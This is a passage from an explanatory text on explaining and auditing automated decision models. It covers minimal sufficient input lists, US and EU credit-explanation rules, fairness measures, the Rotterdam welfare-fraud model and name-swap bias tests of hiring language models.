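Additive models are an important exception. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each input. To find the smallest sufficient subset, its method ranks the inputs by how far each could push the score toward the opposite decision, then searches that ranking for the point at which the list becomes sufficient. The earlier loan score shows why this works. The applicant with a high income, high debt, no telephone and a score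 of 54 could gain 20 points from low debt, 6 from listing a telephone and nothing from income. Holding only debt fixed is not enough, because listing a telephone would raise the score to the approval line of 60. Holding both debt and the telephone fixed is enough, so the subset does not need income, even though income is the most influential input on average.

The method needs the largest possible effect of each input, not just its effect at a few sampled values. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues give an example from home-equity credit data in which a reader of the usual charts could conclude that one input was enough for a positive result, even though small changes in either of two others could reverse it.

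### Minimal lists for one case and for a population

A less demanding goal is a subset-minimal list, which becomes insufficient if any input is removed. Low income, high debt and short employment form such a list for the refused applicant, although a list of two also exists. Under the strict test, an analyst can find a subset-minimal list by starting with all the inputs and dropping each in turn if the rest are still sufficient. The order affects the result, since dropping the missed payment first leads to a list of three and dropping income first leads to the list of two.

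Bassan, Huang and Katz found that this simple procedure also works with probabilities if the explanation covers a whole population, but can fail if it covers one person. For a population, the list is sufficient if a random applicant and another with the same values for the listed inputs receive the same decision often enough. In the five-input rule, two random applicants receive the same decision 65% of the time, and two with the same income and debt do so 83.5% of the time. For a yes-or-no decision, the rate of disagreement between such pairs is the unexplained share multiplied by twice the variance of the decision.

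Adding an input to the list never lowers this agreement, because dividing people into finer groups cannot make the groups more mixed on average. So once removing any single input would take agreement below the target, removing several would too, and the analyst can stop. When the population is a fixed data set, the procedure takes polynomial time, even for a neural network. Removing inputs also avoids a problem in the earlier four-input model, where an analyst who added inputs one at a time would probably have missed x₃ and x₄.

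Adding an input to the list that explains one person's decision can make the list worse. Suppose the lender refused someone with a high income because of a missed payment and no guarantor. The chance of refusal is 22.5% with nothing held fixed, but only 5% with the high income held fixed. An analyst can therefore end up with a list from which no single input can be removed, even though removing two or more together would leave a sufficient list. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a subset-minimal list (one that contains no smaller sufficient list) for one decision by a neural network or an ensemble of trees, even on a fixed data set.

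The tractable result is of limited use to an applicant, who wants to know why she herself was refused. Its guarantee also covers only the data set. If the list included an exact account number, no two people would share a value, so each person would be compared only with themselves and the account number alone would appear sufficient. Exact incomes cause a milder form of the same problem. An auditor should group such values into ranges and measure agreement again on new cases. The same population can also have almost as many subset-minimal lists as there are subsets of the inputs, so finding one does not show that the model depends on those particular inputs.

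### Testing a reason on the deployed model

An auditor can test a statement such as "refused because of a missed payment and no guarantor" without solving any of these hard problems:

1. Search past records for approved applicants with the same two values. A fully sufficient reason applies to everyone who shares it, so one approval by the same model disproves it.
2. Hold the two values fixed, replace the rest with those of randomly chosen applicants, and run the model. If it refuses all of 300 such cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would approve at most about 1% of them.
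3. Search deliberately for an exception, starting with the cases that came closest to approval. Random draws can easily miss a rare combination.
4. Release each listed value in turn. If the refusals continue, that input is unnecessary.
5. Make the changes that the statement seems to recommend, and check whether the model approves the applicant.

The first step does not require access to the model, but it can only disprove a reason. A high faithfulness score for a stand-in cannot replace these tests.

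### Networks trained to give short reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur also trained networks to supply their own sufficient subsets. Each network outputs a prediction, along with a score for each input, and the high-scoring inputs form the proposed subset. During training, a second pass keeps those inputs and replaces the rest. Training penalizes wrong predictions, subsets that do not preserve the network's prediction, and large subsets.

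On handwritten digits, the reasons averaged 1.4% of the pixels, and an attack that made small changes to the rest of the image failed to alter the prediction in 99.3% of cases. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points. Results were worse on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the reasons used 13.0% of the pixels, the prediction stayed the same in 90.4% of cases, and accuracy fell by 2.0 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the reasons used only 0.46% of the pixels, but the prediction stayed the same in just 80.9% of cases, and accuracy fell by 4.7 points. The true rates may be lower, because the attack can miss a change that would have altered the prediction.

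The reasons for text were much longer. For movie reviews, they included 29% of the words when a neutral marker replaced the rest, and they held in 98% of cases. When random words replaced the rest, the reasons included 50% of the words, which is too many for a short explanation, and held in 96% of cases.

This approach might suit a lender that is building a new model and can accept some loss of accuracy. It doesn't explain a model already in use, since training changes the model. An auditor would also have to test the reasons, because the network can still produce insufficient ones.

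### Sufficient pixels that make no sense to people

A sufficient subset can be correct and still look absurd. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) showed this with the image classifiers of the time in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, until 5% of the pixels were left. For ImageNet, they removed pixels in batches, which is faster, and kept 10%.

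One CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate on full images and 94.8% accurate on a selected 5% of their pixels. With a random 5%, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people who saw the selected pixels from 100 images identified only 19% correctly. In ImageNet images, the pixels that were enough for a network to answer confidently were often near the border. The network could recognize a photograph of pizza mainly from the plate and the table, and one of a panda partly from bamboo.

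Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model finds strong evidence in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. They argue that the patterns are real features of the data sets, because new networks trained only on the selected pixels also did well. These networks reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.4% on ImageNet, where a network that used full images reached about 77%.

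The retraining results are weaker evidence than they look, because a network with access to the whole image selected which pixels to keep. The positions of those pixels may reveal that network's answer, and a new network could learn to use them. This might explain why networks trained on full images classified only 26% to 29% of images correctly from pixels selected by another network. The main finding does not depend on retraining, since the original network still gave its usual answers when 95% of the image was missing.

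Averaging several networks made the sufficient subsets larger, as did randomly hiding pixels during both training and use. Carter and colleagues regarded these as partial remedies and thought better training data was needed.

These experiments are old, and the later evidence comes from similar networks. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur applied the same general method to ordinary networks of a standard 2016 design, the subsets were even smaller, at 0.87% of a CIFAR-10 image (about nine pixels) and 0.15% of an ImageNet image. They withstood small changes to the other pixels in 85% and 77% of cases, respectively. The problem therefore persisted in networks of this type, but that is little evidence about the image models of 2026.

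An absurd reason may be the most useful result an auditor can get. If a credit model refuses people because of the font in their uploaded documents, a faithful explanation has to include the font. An explanation method that favors sensible-looking inputs could hide this defect.

### Whether people make better use of a short model

Researchers usually assume that people understand a model better when it has fewer inputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw a model with two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the weight on each input and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the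 same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, and those who saw two inputs and their weights were the most accurate. They followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight inputs and no weights, although following it more closely would have improved their own estimates.

The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave much the same results.

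Two later experiments suggest that this was probably because the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Participants who could see the weights were better at correcting mistakes when they made their own estimates before seeing the model. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

These participants were members of the public working with a simple additive model, so experienced loan officers might behave differently. Bassan, Huang and Katz also cite studies in which sufficient and contrastive reasons helped people predict a model's output better than weights did, but predicting a model's output is different from noticing its mistakes. A lender whose staff review automated refusals should have them record their own judgment first and flag unusual applications, instead of relying on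 a short list of reasons to reveal errors.

### Reasons for refusal under US credit law

US law already requires lenders to give short explanations. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender does not have to give a set number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful", so four is the customary limit. Separate rules on credit reports require disclosure of up to four key factors behind a credit score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy Regulation B.

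The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. It must name a factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The comments give the example of "age of automobile", and the same logic would apply to a font. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

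The comments accept two methods for choosing reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for people who scored at or just above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The comments also accept other methods that give substantially similar results.

These methods can disagree even for a simple score. The applicant with a high income, high debt and no telephone has 54 points, and the passing mark is 60. The only people at or just above that mark have a high income, high debt and a telephone, so the first method gives the missing telephone as the only reason. She is 10 points below the average for all applicants on debt and 5.4 below on the telephone, so the second method puts debt first. Neither method applies directly to the five-input rule, where a missed payment has no fixed number of points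 because its effect depends on whether there is a guarantor.

A short, true list of reasons can therefore meet the US duty if it contains the principal reasons and the model used them. The list does not have to be a sufficient subset or tell the applicant how to get approved. Postcode would fail as a reason for a refusal by a model that uses only income, however well it predicted the decision. Reasons taken from a simpler substitute for the model, like the two-feature rule that matched the accuracy of COMPAS, might also fail. The hardest case is a refusal that results from a dozen factors of similar weight, since a list of four may leave out others that are just as important.

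CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and CFPB (2023) addressed whether lenders that use AI could rely on sample reasons that did not fit the case. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both documents as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how the rule applies to complex models, but did not repeal the rule or exempt algorithms from it.

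### The right to an explanation in the European Union

EU law requires more than a list of factors. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The information she later received suggested her credit was very good, and the assessment company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

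The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The court held that, even if the model is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

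The court suggested that telling the person how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. So a short list of factors probably fails by itself, but it could meet the duty if it also describes the effect of changing them. For the applicant under the five-input rule, the explanation should cover pairs of changes, since describing only one change at a time would wrongly suggest that nothing could have helped.

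A company also can't refuse to explain simply by claiming that its model is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. An applicant may therefore receive a short explanation while a regulator checks it against the full model.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to ask an organization that used certain high-risk AI systems in a decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It therefore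 probably matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, because the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover that situation.

Whether Article 86 already applies to credit scoring is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed key obligations. The new date for systems classed as high-risk because of their use is December 2, 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. However, the provision classifying these systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue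 that the right has no effect until December 2027.

A short, accurate list of inputs could give the main elements of a decision, as Article 86 requires, but it would not explain the system's role. The lender would also have to explain whether the loan officer treated the score as final, weighed it against other evidence, or used it only to decide which applications to examine.

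## Auditing a scoring system for discrimination from a short list of inputs

A lender could give every refused applicant accurate reasons and still treat one group worse than another, because the reasons for a single refusal don't show how groups compare. A short-list audit, which varies only the decisive inputs, can partly test for this. If a protected attribute such as sex is among the decisive inputs, the auditor can change it in every record, run the model again and count the decisions that change. Any changed decisions show that the model uses the attribute directly. If the records include each person's group, the auditor can also look for strong proxies by checking how well the decisive inputs, separately and together, predict it.

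Both checks take little effort and are worth doing first, but a clean result covers only the inputs on the list. The 2021 proposal to review about ten features concerned accountability and included no broader guarantee. The harm that the remaining inputs could cause depends on the unexplained share and the size of the group.

### Fairness measures as sensitivity indices

Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, show that several common definitions of fairness are closely related to the indices used to measure an input's influence. The auditor treats the protected attribute S like any other input, even if the model never receives it. With f for the model's output and Y for what actually happened, each definition requires one quantity to be zero:

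- Statistical parity means that every group has the same average output. The quantity is Var(E[f | S]), which becomes the first-order index of S when divided by Var(f).
- Avoiding disparate treatment means that S makes no difference among people who are otherwise identical. The quantity is E[Var(f | every input except S)].
- Equality of odds means that groups have the same average output among people with the same actual outcome. The quantity is E[Var(E[f | S, Y] | Y)].
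- Avoiding disparate mistreatment means that the average error is the same in every group. The quantity is Var(E[error | S]).

(In the paper's own table, the second quantity is conditional on all the inputs. If those include S, it is zero for every model, so the condition must leave S out.)

An auditor who already has code for sensitivity indices can therefore reuse much of it. The results need translating, though, because an index depends on the size of the group as well as on the size of the gap. If a group is a fraction p of the population and its average differs from everyone else's by Δ, then

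first-order index = p(1 − p)·Δ² / Var(f)

An index of 1% means a gap of 0.2 standard deviations if the group is half the population, but 1 standard deviation if the group is 1% of the population.

Bénesse and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and found a lower index for race than for sex. They say this is why there was less discrimination by race. They also cite an earlier estimate of the ratio of favorable outcomes between groups, where 1 means equality. The ratio was 0.54 to 0.63 for ethnic origin and 0.34 to 0.37 for sex, which supports their conclusion. The index by itself is weaker support, because ethnic minorities are a smaller part of the data set than women, so race would have a lower index even if the gap were the same.

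The first-order index also compares only averages. Suppose everyone in one group scores 55, while half of another group scores 50 and half scores 60. The index is zero, but a lender that approves scores of 60 or above would approve nobody from the first group and half of the second. Bénesse and colleagues address this with Cramér–von Mises indices, which are calculated by turning the score into a yes-or-no result at each possible cutoff, computing an index for each result and taking a weighted average. An auditor who knows the real cutoff can analyze the yes-or-no decision directly.

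### What a zero index leaves open

When inputs are correlated, Bénesse and colleagues calculate four indices for each attribute. A first-order index and a total index include any influence the attribute shares with other inputs, and a second pair, called independent, excludes it. In one simulation, the model's output was 2·X, and X had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute S. The first-order index of S was 0.25 and its independent first-order index was 0, because S affected the output only through X. When the output was 0.7·X + 0.3·S, the theoretical values of these two indices were 0.53 and 0.09.

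A first-order index of zero shows that the groups' average scores are equal. It doesn't rule out direct use of the attribute, because a model could deduct points from women and offset the deduction by giving points for another input on which women tend to do better.

The independent total index is the conditional importance described earlier, so it can be zero for an input the model uses if the other inputs reveal its value, as a title such as "Mr" reveals sex. Bénesse and colleagues take a zero to mean that S has no direct effect on the outcome, but their own results give reason for caution. For COMPAS, they report an independent index of zero for every variable, including age, which is in the tool's published formula. To find out whether a model uses sex, the auditor should change the sex in each record, leave the title unchanged and run the model again.

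Two attributes can together determine a model's output even when neither has a main effect. This can happen in the paper's example, where the output is S₁·S₂, as it can with the match between loan term and purpose. A total index of zero for S₁ rules out every effect that involves S₁. Bénesse and colleagues argue that total indices solve the problem because the model is then fair for any intersection that includes S₁. This is slightly too strong, since a model that penalizes S₂ alone would still treat people with both traits worse than people with neither.

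### How much harm a small unexplained share can hide

Suppose the decisive inputs leave an unexplained share e of a score's variance s², and a group makes up a fraction p of the population. The largest difference between the group's average score and the average those inputs predict for it follows in four steps:

1. For each person, take the difference between the actual score and the best prediction from the decisive inputs. The average square of this difference over the whole population is e·s².
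2. Let d be its average within the group. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the squared differences within the group average at least d².
3. The group is a fraction p of the population, so it contributes at least p·d² to the overall average.
4. Therefore p·d² ≤ e·s², and the size of d is at most s·√(e/p).

The table gives this limit in standard deviations of the score.

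| Unexplained share | Group is 50% of people | Group is 10% | Group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

A list that accounts for 96% of the variance therefore allows a gap of two standard deviations for a group of 1%. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 standard deviations for that group, the list would have to account for at least 99.99% of the variance, which few short lists are likely to do. The same calculation is much more reassuring for men and women, since a list that leaves 1% of the variance unexplained can hide a gap of at most 0.14 standard deviations.

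For the loan score with the telephone penalty, income and debt left 1% of the variance unexplained and the affected group was 10% of applicants, so the group could score at most 5.7 points below what income and debt predicted. It scored 5.4 points below, close to the limit. For the lender's decisions, 9% of the variance was unexplained, which allows a shortfall in the approval rate of up to 47 percentage points. The actual shortfall was 22.5 points. The formula therefore gives the largest possible gap, and the actual harm may be far smaller or absent.

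The unexplained variance limits how far all groups, taken together, can be from their predictions. With 4% unexplained, one group making up 1% of the population could be two standard deviations away from its prediction, or four separate groups of that size could each be one standard deviation away, but not both.

The unexplained share has to describe real applicants, so if inputs are correlated, the auditor should draw new values for the omitted inputs from people with the same decisive inputs. The limit also covers only the part of the gap that the decisive inputs fail to predict. If a group has lower incomes and the model uses income, the resulting gap adds to that part, and the auditor must know who belongs to the group to measure it.

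An auditor who has that information can usually compare scores directly instead of relying on the guarantee. Scores from about 400 members of a group are enough to estimate the group's average score to within 0.1 standard deviations, provided their scores vary about as much as everyone else's.

### Two traits that do harm only together

A small example reaches almost exactly two standard deviations. Let

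score = A − 2·g₁·g₂

where A stands for everything the decisive inputs contribute and has a variance of 1. Each g equals 1 for people with a certain trait and 0 for everyone else. Each trait occurs in 10% of people, independently of the other trait and of A, so 1% of people have both and lose two points.

People with the first trait lose 0.2 points on average, because one in ten of them also has the second. This main effect has a variance of 0.2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0036. The whole deduction has a variance of 2² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0396, and subtracting the variances of both main effects leaves 0.0324 for the interaction.

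| Part of the score | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 96.2% |
| First trait alone | 0.0036 | 0.35% |
| Second trait alone | 0.0036 | 0.35% |
| Both traits jointly | 0.0324 | 3.1% |

A short-list audit would examine only A. An auditor who also compared people with and without each trait would find gaps of 0.2 points, a tenth of the 2 points that people with both traits lose. If A follows a bell curve and the lender approves every score above zero, it approves 50% of people who have at most one of the traits and 2.3% of people who have both. But it approves 45% of all people with the first trait, a rate that might not raise concern.

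Kearns and colleagues gave a more extreme case, a classifier that approves only black men and white women, where comparisons by race alone or gender alone find no disparity. They propose requiring fairness for a large class of subgroups, such as every combination of protected attributes. Their standard multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population and limits the product. In the earlier example, people with both traits have an approval rate 47 percentage points below the overall rate, but they are 1% of the population, so the product is only 0.0047. A group that was half the population would reach the same product with a gap of less than one point. The weighting is reasonable because nobody can measure the rates of tiny groups accurately, but an auditor who uses it must set a very strict limit to catch even large gaps in small groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial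 Intelligence (AI)* states the requirement without the weighting. That version protects small groups better but needs much more data.

The same survey describes a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues in which common methods for making models fairer often passed the checks on single groups but left substantial gaps for intersections of those groups. A lender that has corrected for race and for sex separately may therefore not have corrected for the two combined.

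### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with the magazine WIRED and had a level of access that outsiders rarely get to a government model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city released the model file and code after long negotiations and disclosed the training data by accident.

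The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, district, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It was a gradient boosting machine made of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Because later questions in a tree depend on earlier answers, having children could raise one person's score and barely affect another's.

The journalists ran two kinds of test, counting anyone in the top tenth of scores as flagged. In the first, which corresponds to statistical parity, they compared people as they appeared in the training data, for example men with women. In the second, which corresponds to direct use, they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. They also changed several inputs at once to create profiles. The table gives some results from the second method.

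| Everyone changed to | Compared with | Relative chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.25 |
| Poor Dutch | Good Dutch | 2.22 |
| Mothers with financial difficulties | Men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 |

A review of the few most influential inputs would have immediately found a serious problem with age. According to the city's evaluation, age was the most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model's higher scores for younger people were based on very few examples.

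The same review could easily have missed the effect of language. About 20 inputs recorded some aspect of it, so a ranking of single inputs would have divided its influence among them. The most influential, whether someone had passed the Dutch language requirement, might have made the list, but the reviewer would have seen only part of the penalty. District had a similar problem because the city had split it into nine yes-or-no columns. Braun and colleagues found more than 130 rules linking inputs, such as the rule that a parent must have at least one child, and changed linked inputs together.

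Gender would probably have looked unimportant, even though women were 25% more likely to be flagged. Changing gender moved the average score by almost 0.02, less than a fifth of age's largest effect. Variance depends on the square of a difference, so in a measure based on variance, gender would have had roughly a thirtieth of age's influence, other things being equal.

Comparing average scores would also have understated the effect of gender. Women in the training data scored only 0.01 higher than men, half the difference the journalists found when they changed gender alone, because other inputs partly offset the penalty. In artificial data designed to resemble the real records, the offset was large enough that men were slightly more likely to be flagged, even though being female still raised a person's score. For parents, other inputs added to the disadvantage and accounted for most of it.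 Parents were overrepresented among flagged people by a factor of almost 1.7, but making everyone a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09.

The fivefold result for migrant mothers is the most striking, but it does not prove a large interaction, because several separate penalties can add up and carry many people past a cutoff. The published scores allow a direct check for one pair of inputs, gender and parenthood. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score of people with children and 0.022 to that of people without, so the two inputs hardly interacted on average. The fivefold result also compares two extreme profiles, and more than 26% of the data set crossed the threshold when everyone's inputs were changed to those of a migrant mother. Whatever the mechanism, a person with all of these characteristics faced a far higher risk than any single-input test would suggest.

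The investigation could not determine whether the model made more mistakes about some groups, because the city withheld its records of who had broken the rules. Groups that break the rules more often would score higher even under an accurate model. But this model was not very accurate, since the city's evaluation found it only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, which suggests a rate of perhaps 32% among the cases the model selected. The tests also used the training data, which was not representative of welfare recipients, and some of the altered records described people who are unlikely to exist.

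### What the city and its auditors concluded

In 2021, two years before the journalists published, the city's own auditors, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. They also found that the city had taken too few precautions. The city accepted all six of their recommendations. Its code included a script to check whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented among high scores, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse that nobody had used it. The script would have missed language anyway, because it checked only those four categories.

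Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. It told the journalists that its own tests had reached similar conclusions, that it had changed the selection of inputs four times, and that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the city executive disputed some of the framing, telling councilors that the model selected people for a periodic interview, not a fraud investigation, and that interviewers followed the same procedure regardless of how a person had been selected. By then the city had also paused work on a replacement.

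The Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the official entry for the model, explains that the city abandoned the improved version because it could not rule out bias through information related to origin, such as language skills. Its English translation also states that the algorithm did not process data such as nationality, age or health status. This is hard to reconcile with the city's own ranking, which put age first, and an auditor relying on this description would have missed the model's most influential input.

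In November 2023, an independent committee published non-binding advice on which of Rotterdam's inputs a city could acceptably use. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) lists age, missed appointments and type of household among the acceptable inputs, and sex, postcode, low literacy, number of children, ADHD, visits to a psychologist and assertiveness among the unacceptable ones. Because the committee judged inputs by legality, relevance, subjectivity and the risk of proxy discrimination, it accepted the most influential input and rejected many weaker ones. It also judged the training method too complex to explain to the people the model selected. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, a later report by the city's auditors was considerably milder than their first.

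Amsterdam chose a shorter list from the start. Lighthouse Reports describes its model for screening welfare applications as an "explainable boosting machine" with 15 inputs, none of which explicitly named gender or race. An auditor can examine all 15 and so won't overlook an influential one. The auditor still needs to compare results across groups, because ordinary inputs can together reveal which group a person belongs to.

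### A fuller audit

A more reliable audit starts with people's outcomes and uses the decisive inputs to help explain any gaps:

1. Obtain group labels for a random sample of the people the model scores.
2. Compare decisions across groups and across their intersections, using the cutoff that the operator really uses.
3. Where the true outcomes are available, compare error rates in the same way.
4. Change each protected attribute the model receives, and estimate total indices for these attributes and for blocks of related inputs.
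5. Compare groups among people with similar decisive inputs.
6. Check every important gap on data that played no part in finding it.

Group labels can be the hardest part of an audit, because privacy law restricts the collection of data such as ethnicity. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Dutch privacy regulator will let the tax authority use sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination. In November, the regulator found that the authority was still doing too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria (Dagblad010, *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond*, 2026).

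Calculating error rates requires a record of what happened, which operators often have only for people the model selected. A lender, for example, never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The best remedy is to investigate some people at random, as Rotterdam did. El Aazani and colleagues recommend continuing such samples so that a model's past selections don't keep reinforcing themselves.

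The auditor should report several error rates, because groups can have the same rate for one type of error and very different rates for another, as in the dispute over COMPAS. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) calculates such rates from four counts: correct and incorrect predictions of failure, and correct and incorrect predictions of success. Publishing those counts for each group lets readers calculate whichever rate they consider important.

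In the fourth step, the auditor should change related inputs together. An auditor of the Rotterdam model could replace all 20 language inputs at once with those of another real person, which keeps the combination plausible, and calculate a total index for the whole block. The auditor then needs to convert that index into a gap. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, a total index of only 0.01% can correspond to a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations. If the model never receives an attribute, the auditor can't change it and has to compare real groups and test likely proxies instead.

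Comparing similar people can locate a problem that an average makes look smaller. In the loan example, the 25-point gap in approval rates comes entirely from applicants with high incomes and high debts, among whom the gap is 100 points. Grouping applicants by the two decisive inputs, income and debt, was enough to show where the harm occurred, although neither input caused it.

This kind of comparison can also hide discrimination. If an auditor of the Rotterdam model compared migrants only with other people who had equally poor Dutch, the results would not show the language penalty. The auditor should therefore report the gap both before and after matching people on their decisive inputs, and justify treating people differently based on any matched input that predicts group membership.

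### Small groups and false alarms

An approval rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points when measured on 100 people, and five points when measured on 400. An auditor needs about 780 members of a small group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between it and a very large group. If the small group is 1% of applicants, that means about 78,000 records. Comparing error rates takes even more records, because each rate uses only part of the group, such as the people who repaid. *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (Jourdan, 2024) found that standard fairness measures were inconsistent for classifiers of LinkedIn biographies, particularly on smaller data sets.

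An auditor can test how a model responds to age by inventing records of young applicants, but cannot use those records to learn how many real young people the model flags or how often it is wrong about them.

Kearns and colleagues give a more encouraging figure. Combinations of d protected attributes define 2ᵈ groups, but the data needed to estimate one average for each group grows only in proportion to d. However, these are averages over the whole population, such as the share of all applicants who belong to the group and get approved. To get the group's own approval rate, the auditor has to divide by the group's share of applicants, so for a group that makes up 1% of applicants, an error of 0.1 percentage points becomes an error of 10 percentage points.

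Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 175 groups if the auditor counts single traits, pairs and triples. At the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair model would fail about nine of those tests. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests controls the false alarms but requires about two and a half times as many people, or roughly 2,000 in the earlier example. It is often better to search for gaps in one half of the data and test only the largest in the other half. Kearns and colleagues warn against defining groups after seeing the results, since any imperfect model is unfair to "the people it got wrong".

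If there are too many groups to list, the auditor can search for them by training an algorithm to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If it succeeds, its predictions identify a group that the model treats differently, which the auditor can then check on fresh data. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regressions on a data set about communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes, and were able to detect and reduce differences in false-positive rates.

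They also prove that no efficient method is likely to find every such group, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the system is fair. In their example of black men and white women, a regression on race and gender without an interaction term would find nothing, because neither attribute has a separate effect. Whatever the search finds, the auditor should at least test all pairs of protected attributes directly.

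One clean audit is not enough. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the inputs in the 2017–2018 version were the same in 2020–2021. *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) recommends regular checks for bias during both design and use. An operator who knows the test in advance can also make a discriminatory model look harmless.

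## Auditing language models for demographic bias

A credit model has a fixed list of inputs, but a language model that screens job applicants reads free text, so the auditor has to decide what to vary. Auditors usually vary the applicant's name. In a name-swap test, the auditor gives the model the same résumé twice, once with a name common among White Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans, and compares the decisions over many résumés. The method comes from field experiments in which economists sent fictitious applications to real employers.

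Because only the name differs, a consistent gap must come from the name. But the test holds the rest of the prompt fixed, so its result applies only to that prompt:

gap in one context = average gap over all contexts + adjustment for that context

A name's effect in a given prompt is its average effect across prompts, called the main effect, plus an adjustment for the rest of that prompt, called the interaction. A test in one context measures only the sum of the two. If the test finds no gap, the model may ignore names, or it may respond to them only in prompts that the auditor didn't try.

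In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a test of this kind on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White-named applicants for a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for either race or gender.

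Many changes cancel out in these averages. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names by 3 percentage points overall, but its two decisions differed in 15% of pairs. The published totals imply that it favored the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in about 1,460. Particular names, particular job postings or randomness in the model could explain the cancellation, and the average gap can't show which. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries, where changing the name altered how the model framed an applicant without consistently helping either group.

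### How realistic details changed the result

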